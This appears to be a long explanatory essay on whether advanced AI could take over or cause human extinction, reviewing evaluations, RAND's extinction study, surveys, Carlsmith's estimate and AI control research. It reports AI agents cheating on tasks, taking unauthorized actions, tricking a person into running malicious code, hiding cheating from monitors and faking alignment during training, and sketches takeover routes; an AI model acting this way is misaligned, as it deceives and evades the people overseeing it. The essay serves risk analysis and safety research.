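| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater ability doesn't always mean more cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks much depends on how a company trains its models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) summarizes AISI's own tests from July, in which five OpenAI and Anthropic models each did 475 cybersecurity runs and tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of them. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to show whether models improved between July and December.

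A low rate could mean that a company has taught its models to be honest, or that the models have learned to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which prevents models from memorizing them, but models could still recognize that they are being tested. AISI also found that models didn't always admit to cheating when asked, and that their reasoning didn't always reveal it. AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

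Cheating on a small task is also very different from wanting power. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the opposite view, that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. There is some evidence for a connection. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents from both companies took several unauthorized actions in AISI's tests, and that one acted against a person by trying to trick them into running malicious code.

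### Goals that might survive training

A takeover would need goals that last from one task to the next and probably from one model to the next. A model might preserve its goals if it considered how its actions during training would affect future models.

An AI model with a harmful goal could protect that goal by behaving well until training was over. This could work because training changes a model according to what it does. For example, suppose a model values honesty, but its developers are accidentally rewarding flattery. If the model flatters users only to get through training, the developers may see the behavior they were rewarding and leave its honesty mostly intact.

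If developers found a model reasoning like this, one step of MIRI's argument would become more credible, because the model would be treating training as something that could change its goals. Developers would still have to find out whether the model could control the outcome of training, which would require it to predict how training would change it.

### AI that helps with alignment research

AI may also help people find and correct misalignment, and the Hugging Face investigation gives some evidence of how well this works today. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have completed the investigation in the time they had without AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. But the agents showed poor judgment and made errors, most of which the investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided.

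MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned AI for alignment research. This study shows that imperfect AI can already do some of that research well, and thousands of copies could do a lot of it. But someone first had to identify each failure and find a way to measure it. A superintelligence hiding its goals might not show any measurable failure.

The measurements could mislead as well. An AI researcher assigned to lower a deception score could look for ways around it, much as the ExploitGym agents looked for ways around their grader. Vaid cites a 2025 study in which developers trained a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor would flag as cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Researchers can reduce this danger by checking each repair with tests that the AI researcher has never seen.

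### Observations that would favor each side

Nobody can yet test an AI system that could defeat humanity, and a weaker system may behave well because it has no opportunity to do otherwise. Some tests would still provide evidence for or against the view that advanced AI would act against people.

| Test | Result that would support the fear of takeover | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
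| Give agents impossible tasks and an easy way to report them | They go on attacking other systems | They report the problem and stop |
| Give agents a new task with no notes from the old one | They return to the old project or keep collecting access | They do only the new task |
| Offer a way to avoid shutdown that doesn't help with the task | They take it | They ignore it |
| Let agents discover serious wrongdoing by other agents | They join in or hide it from people | They tell a person |
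| Apply repairs that worked in small models to much more capable ones | The faults return or become harder to detect | The faults stay rare, even in new kinds of test |

The second and third tests are the most relevant to takeover, because they distinguish an AI that will do anything to finish its task from one that has lasting aims of its own. The first kind could still cause a catastrophe, but people would have a better chance of preventing it by choosing the AI's tasks carefully and limiting its access.

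METR wants investigators of the Hugging Face attack to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes. OpenAI believes the secret messaging grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If a model trained without that part never starts a message board, that would support Misra's explanation and give developers something specific to fix. If it starts one anyway because cooperation helps with hard tasks, the behavior will be much harder to remove, since companies want AI that succeeds at hard tasks.

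## Whether losing control would mean extinction

MIRI warns that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current methods. It is claiming both that such an AI could kill everyone and that it would. Both claims are about future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, an AI would have to be much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

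A permanent takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but most people would care a great deal whether they and their families survived.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

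One team of researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if AI launched them all, the team expects some people would survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

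Disease was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only about 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995 percent of the population. The RAND team thinks engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they reached, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

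The computer scientist Toby Walsh is more skeptical. In Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026), he points out that viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly. But this is a pattern among natural viruses, so it is less reassuring about engineered ones.

Humanity could also die out after a catastrophe that left some people alive. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have 100 people left, probably without power or food deliveries. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that humanity could end this way if the survivors couldn't support themselves or have children. RAND researchers add that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

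The third route was changing the climate. The RAND team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure how AI would help cause it, and whoever tried would have to hide a huge industrial effort from international monitors.

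The hypothesis therefore came out of the study in worse shape than Vermeer's overall verdict, that killing everyone would be very hard, might suggest. According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
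4. The ability to keep running without people.

The first could come from a person who told an obedient AI to kill everyone. The fourth matters because power stations and data centers would fail as engineers died, and the AI might stop working before it killed the last survivors.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes halting AI development, because halting it would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and invest in AI safety research.

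### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns the public about these dangers, replied that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over, since conquerors seldom do. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might gain control with a similar show of force, or by manipulating the media and hiring people to do what it couldn't. Once in control, it could kill everyone by any method, over any length of time.

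RAND's calculations matter much less if an AI has unlimited time. An AI that ruled the world would not need an almost perfectly lethal disease, because humanity would die out within about 120 years if the AI prevented all births. It would already meet RAND's second requirement, control of the physical systems. It would no longer need to hide anything, and it could wait until robots were able to maintain its power stations. The only requirement left would be the objective of causing human extinction.

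RAND's method can't answer this reply, because it tests attacks on a world in which people are still free to isolate themselves, inspect factories and fight back. Studying more kinds of attack wouldn't change that. Walsh also assumes that people are still free to resist when he objects that a superintelligence bent on making paperclips would need planning permission for its factories, and that courts and protesters would get in the way. They might well stop an AI that still needed permission, but not one that controlled the courts and the police.

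But the reply assumes the AI's control is complete and permanent, and the Dutch example doesn't support that. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country, most of them could expect to live, and foreign armies freed them five years later. People who knew an AI meant to kill them all would have little reason to surrender, so it would have to hide its intentions until resistance was hopeless. RAND's findings still apply to the period before then, and they suggest that suddenly trying to kill everyone would be a risky way to take over and that a patient AI would do better to seek control first.

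The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers had thought of. This is true, so although one convincing scenario would disprove RAND's hypothesis, no study of this kind can show that AI couldn't kill everyone, however many scenarios it rules out. But a method nobody can describe is not evidence that AI could succeed. Walsh calls this kind of argument an "annoying catch-22".

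### Following one failure to its end

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a more general way to examine such scenarios. It distinguishes three possible endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that AI could lead to one of these has to describe the steps from the first failure to the endpoint and support each step with its own evidence. They also have to identify the barriers that could stop each step and explain why those barriers would fail.

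One pathway researchers discuss is the failure of essential services that depend on shared AI. For example, if electricity companies in 30 countries used the same AI model to run their grids, a faulty update could make it shut down power stations in all 30 countries.

| Step | Barriers | Could they fail? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The faulty update reaches every grid | Testing, gradual release, a choice of suppliers | Yes, if every company relies on the same tests |
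| 2. The power cuts stop communications, transport and water | Backup generators, manual controls | Yes, if the cuts last longer than the fuel |
| 3. Governments can't organize repairs | Independent radio networks, trained engineers | Yes, if repair crews need communications and communications need power |
| 4. Civilization never recovers | Surviving knowledge and tools, regions with their own power | It is hard to see why nobody anywhere could rebuild |
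| 5. Everyone dies | People who already live without a power grid | Nothing in the story would kill them |

The accident could kill a huge number of people, but the pathway to extinction stops at the fourth step. Sienicki and Sienicki dispute the idea that people could always use an off switch, because turning off the faulty model would help at the first step but might do little by the third, when each failure is causing the next.

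They also warn against treating barriers as independent. Suppose there are four barriers, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of all four failing would be one in 10,000. But if all four depend on one communications network with a 2 percent chance of breaking down, the chance that they all fail is at least 2 percent, or 200 times as high.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the probability of an existential outcome, but they show how to divide it up:

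P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that people avoid all three endpoints after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and Q is 95 percent, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to one of the endpoints is 0.5 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 3.5 percent, and a study of catastrophes would miss the 3 percent.

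The method works better for accidents than for a hostile superintelligence. In an accident, barriers fail through bad luck or bad design, and people can rebuild afterward. A superintelligence may or may not want people gone, but one that did would look for the weakest barriers and could keep survivors from rebuilding. It could therefore carry out the last two steps, which are missing from the power failure.

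### What sparing people would cost

MIRI argues that an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare people. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) adds the argument that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people well enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

Paul Christiano replied in a comment that sparing people would take a tiny fraction of an AI's resources. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion into space by something closer to a month than a year, which would lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and many other causes that bring them no profit. Another commenter suggests that the AI could prevent rivals by assigning several superintelligent guards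 to every person, which would also use almost none of its resources.

Eli Lifland also thinks that keeping people alive would take an AI little effort. In his August 2026 interview with AXRP, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, although many of his co-authors on *AI 2027* were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. He suggested that an AI could move everyone to Antarctica while its industry boiled the oceans. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI waits about two years after people have lost any chance of stopping it, because waiting does so little to hinder its plans. An AI that can wait that long could also accept a month's delay to keep people alive, so the deaths at the end of the story don't follow from the takeover.

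An AI that sees no reason to keep people alive would not give up even a tiny amount of resources to do so. One possible reason is that it cares slightly about people. A reader of Redwood Research's work on the subject gives the example of an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, eight billion deaths would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would let people keep the solar system, which has one star.

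But a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. If the same AI had to give up a galaxy of 100 billion stars to spare people, it would lose 100 trillion units to avoid a loss of 8 billion, so it would let them die. Slight concern is enough only if the AI gets less and less satisfaction from each additional galaxy, as most people do from each additional dollar. If its satisfaction were the natural logarithm of the number of galaxies it had, giving up one galaxy in a billion would reduce its satisfaction by only a billionth of a unit, and very faint concern would be enough to save everyone.

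Christiano thinks an AI could come to have such concern for people in many ways, because it would owe its existence to them and training produces messy preferences. Soares thinks making a highly capable AI care even a little is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. The AI might also care about something that only resembles people. It might replace them with creatures it found more satisfying, or keep them alive in conditions worse than death. The disagreement between Christiano and Soares is close to the one between Amodei and Byrnes over whether humanlike motives would survive as AI became more capable, and the same experiments would help settle both.

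The other possible reason to spare people is bargaining. After a complete takeover, people would have almost nothing to offer, but an AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. Some researchers also propose acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate cooperate based on predictions about each other. For example, humans who had kept control in another world might simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that spared people. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation might spare people too. Nobody can test whether an AI would reason this way, so it would be unwise to rely on it. People would have a much better chance of making a deal before a takeover, while they still had computers and legal rights to offer.

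### Why an AI might kill people anyway

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, tried in 2025 to put numbers on these considerations. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives his guess that if misaligned AI seized all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and there would be about a 25 percent chance of extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He considers three possible causes:

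| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth destroys what people need to live | 15% |
| The takeover kills everyone | 5%, if industrial growth doesn't |
| The AI wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | 4% |

These add up to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which brings the average to about half:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

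His estimate for industrial growth starts with an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive. He allows a 20 percent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, which leaves a 68 percent chance that the AI keeps them alive. He raises this somewhat because the AI might have a strong reason, or might not want rapid growth.

A slight reason might not be enough if the AI were so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it. The AI might also never get around to such a minor priority, just as people and organizations neglect many easy things they would like to do. Or several AI systems might be competing. A month's delay would make almost no difference to an AI with no rivals, but it could mean defeat in a war. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason that people would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long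 conflicts, because he thinks one system would probably win quickly.

How many people die during the takeover depends partly on how powerful the AI is. A weak AI might have to carry out threats or kill most people to be sure of winning, while an overwhelmingly powerful one could safely leave them alone. Killing fewer people might also help the AI keep human allies for as long as it needed them.

The reader who proposed the example with stars puts the chance of even slight concern or a successful bargain at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With 12.5 percent in place of Greenblatt's 85 percent, and the rest of the calculation unchanged, the chance that a slight reason would save people from industrial growth falls from 68 percent to 10 percent. The two mostly agree about how an AI would reason, but their different guesses about its motives change the likely outcome from survival to extinction.

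Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do, since the survivors would be powerless and most of the future's value would probably be lost. A commenter on Soares's essay objects that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that warnings of certain death should therefore be accurate. The estimates also have a practical use. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, so defenses against them could save lives even if they couldn't prevent a takeover in the long run.

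## How likely the worst cases are and how much weight they deserve

Greenblatt's figures apply only if AI has already taken over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the probability of a takeover or some other AI catastrophe, ranging from less than 0.01 percent, from Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, because AI has never caused such a catastrophe. But we can ask how people arrived at them, and how much a sensible policy depends on which is right.

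### Surveys of AI researchers

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This suggests widespread unease, but it doesn't show how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is, since someone could want to slow down because of either a 1 percent or a 50 percent risk.

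The best-known figures on likelihood come from an older survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In the fall of 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

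The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would produce the same median and mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the real answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The 5 percent median is therefore the middle answer from a group that disagrees.

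Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some randomly chosen respondents about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median rose to 10 percent. It would be inconsistent for one person to give this version a higher probability, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

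The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects AI to run the world and treat people kindly might answer 2 percent or 60 percent, depending on whether they count that as severe disempowerment.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI might cause it. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found little concern about human survival, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Both results can be right, because researchers can worry most about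 something else and still accept that AI could cause human extinction.

The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, gives good reasons to doubt that the result arose because worried researchers were more likely to answer. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This makes bias less likely, but it also suggests that many answers were quick guesses.

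In other surveys, who takes part can have a very large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a nearly identical question to the audience of a Harvard event on the subject. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent even before the event began. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Most of them work on the problem because they think the risk is high, so their average is weak evidence of what an outsider would conclude after the same amount of study. One of them put extinction below 10 percent and thought most of the danger was permanent disempowerment.

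Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers vary far less than researchers' do, probably because the models were trained on the same human writing, including these surveys. The answers are poor evidence about the risk and could give users the false impression that experts agree.

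### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions about events over the next few months or years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists and paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

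*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for trusting the superforecasters. Participants who thought catastrophe less likely were better at predicting what other participants would say, and the limited evidence on long-range forecasting also slightly favors generalists over specialists.

Later results weakened that argument. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters underestimated it more, giving an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI advances that later happened, compared with 24.6 percent from specialists. The superforecasters could still be right that AI won't kill everyone, but those whose low estimates relied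 on slow progress now have a reason to raise them.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for numbers this far apart, is about 1.5 percent. The choice of average can therefore change a single "expert estimate" more than sixfold.

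A newer panel's forecasts are more useful because they separate the danger of AI from the speed of its progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate is 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

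A reader can combine these figures with their own view of AI progress. Ignoring everything between the two scenarios, someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance gets:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

With a 70 percent chance of rapid progress, the result is 7.6 percent. The panel answered in May and June 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI sooner. The question also leaves out takeovers and dictatorships that kill few people, so the total risk of an existential catastrophe could be higher.

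The superforecasters on this panel give a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62 percent from experts. If they are as skeptical of extinction as the superforecasters of 2022 were, their doubt must be about whether such an event would grow into extinction. The power-grid example stopped at its fourth step because of the same gap between an accident and extinction.

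### Warnings from inside AI companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

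These people see models before the public does, so their warnings are good evidence that something about the companies' conduct deserves an outside investigation. But early access doesn't make their probability estimates reliable, because knowing how to train a model gives no special insight into how governments, armies or markets would respond to it.

Readers can also misinterpret a well-known estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Paul Christiano at 46 percent. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. At the same time, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most humans would die at 20 percent. A reader who took 46 percent as his estimate for extinction would have a figure more than twice what he gave for the death of most humans.

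### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to show the reasoning behind such a number in the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at skills that bring power | 65% |
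| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the steps gives the total:

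0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the probabilities of the first two steps alone could now justify a similar change. Few people still doubt that very capable AI agents are possible by 2070, and companies are already building agents as fast as they can. Setting both steps to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9 percent.

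Two people could find each other's estimates reasonable at every step and still reach totals that differ by a factor of almost seven. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives a total of 12 percent, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8 percent.

Long chains of probabilities like this often produce estimates that are too low. People hesitate to call any step 98 percent likely and settle for 90 percent, but over ten steps that lowers the result from 82 percent to 35 percent. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance of clearing each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles has a better than even chance of clearing the fourth, because his success shows that he is stronger than he looked. Yudkowsky calls such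 errors the multiple-stage fallacy. A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith's leaves out coups, terrorism and the gradual loss of control.

The same mistake can make a result too high. Suppose AI misbehaves either often and visibly, so that people are well prepared, or rarely and without warning. In the first case, the chance of serious misbehavior is 90 percent and the chance that it leads to disaster is 10 percent. In the second case, these figures are reversed. If the two cases are equally likely, each probability averages 50 percent, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance of disaster. But the chance in either case is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. Leaving out a step at which people might have saved themselves can also make the result too high.

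Carlsmith's figures are conditional, which in principle avoids these errors if the person estimating them really imagines that the earlier steps have happened. The calculation is most useful for showing where two people disagree. A skeptic who puts the fifth step at 4 percent instead of 40 has to defend the specific claim that people would almost always regain control after a trillion dollars of damage.

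### Expected value, maximin and Sunstein's insurance

Suppose a government can let AI companies proceed or make them wait ten years. A catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. The delay would do 100 units of harm through lost medicines and growth, but would cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent.

Expected value means multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The expected losses are:

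Proceed: 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

Delay: 100 + 0.03 × 10,000 = 400

The delay is worthwhile, and it would be equally worthwhile if it cut the risk from 50 percent to 48 percent, because only the size of the reduction matters. If it cut the risk by less than one percentage point, it would do more harm than good, however high the risk was. A government needs to know how much a particular policy would change the risk, but much of the public argument is about the total. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the odds depend on how people build AI, and he rejects the picture of its development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

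Maximin compares only worst cases, which leads to choices that are hard to take seriously. Under maximin, the better choice in this example is to proceed, because a catastrophe could still happen after the delay and the total loss would then be 10,100 units instead of 10,000. If the delay removed the risk completely, delaying would be the better choice whenever the delay itself lost less than 10,000 units, even if the original risk had been one in a billion.

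The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might do serious harm. Precautions can do serious harm too, so such a rule can forbid every option, including doing nothing. He proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should take even improbable ones seriously and pay something extra for a margin of safety, as a family buys fire insurance although it expects to lose money on the policy. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to eliminate the worst case, provided the precaution isn't too expensive and doesn't create comparable dangers.

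In the example, suppose experts can say only that the delay would reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Its expected benefit is then between 10 and 200 units, and it sacrifices 100 units, so expected value doesn't clearly settle whether to delay. Sunstein's principle supports the delay because 100 units is a modest sacrifice for protection against a loss of 10,000, but it would not support a delay that sacrificed 5,000.

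### Tiny probabilities and the cost of waiting

When the stakes are enormous, expected value can favor a tiny reduction in risk over saving thousands of lives for certain. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, the future could contain 10¹⁶ human lives. On that basis, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average, more than a hospital that is certain to save 9,000. But nobody can tell whether a given project lowers the risk by one in a trillion or raises it by the same amount, and a government that reasoned this way could end up obeying whoever described the largest disaster.

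This is a good reason to ignore minute probabilities that rest only on a story. It is less relevant to the total risk from AI, because even the skeptics' figures aren't minute. Applied to 8.2 billion people, the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent gives about 31 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The objection works better against claims that a particular essay, conference or law will save the world.

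Another objection is that waiting costs lives, which makes Vermeer's point about lost benefits more serious. Bostrom has argued on both sides of this question. In the 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he calculated that for someone who values all possible future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people who are already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence could give them 1,400, they would gain from building it as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent:

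1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

That figure compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most proposals are to build it later. About 62 million people die each year, so roughly 620 million, or 7.6 percent of the people now alive, would die during a ten-year delay. If a superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 7.6 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.76 points would be enough. Bostrom suggests moving quickly toward advanced AI and then possibly pausing briefly before using it fully.

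Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will accept a longer delay. The disagreement about waiting is therefore partly about ethics, and better forecasts would not resolve it.

### Why Shlegeris plans for the worst

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gives reasons to prepare for worst cases even if the number of future lives at stake isn't large. In a 2021 post on worst-case thinking, he pointed out that people who say "assume the worst" can have different reasons for saying it and often confuse them.

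The most important reason to give worst cases weight is that an AI system might be an adversary that looks for weaknesses in its safeguards. Suppose a monitor misses one kind of harmful action in 10,000. A system that does harm only by accident will rarely take that kind of action. But a system that wants to cause harm and knows about the gap will choose it the first time, so the monitor's average performance is irrelevant.

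Shlegeris and Greenblatt later developed this idea into a research program called AI control. Developers can't yet tell reliably whether a model has hidden goals, but they can test whether their safeguards would stop a model that did. They ask people or another model to act as a hostile AI and try to get past the safeguards. If these attempts fail, the developers have some protection whether the chance of a hostile model is 2 percent or 50 percent, so they don't have to settle the argument between MIRI and its critics first.

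No safeguard can stop an AI with unlimited abilities, so researchers using this method assume the worst about a model's motives but measure what it can do. The method therefore stops working somewhere short of superintelligence, when people can no longer play the hostile AI convincingly. This kind of worst-case planning takes few enough resources to be justified even at low probabilities, but Shlegeris doesn't think the probability is low. Commenting on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent.

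### A ban, a long delay or a slower pace

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. A ban fits MIRI's scenario best, because slowing most companies down isn't enough if one careless company can build a system like Sable that kills everyone. A ban would also prevent coups that depend on superintelligence, but it would do little about terrorists who use weaker AI or companies that gradually replace people with it.

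The main objections to a pause concern enforcement. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026). That is a serious worry for anyone who fears permanent dictatorship, but governments would mainly need to watch large data centers, which are easier to find than individual programmers. The US Treasury, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), objects that China wouldn't pause.

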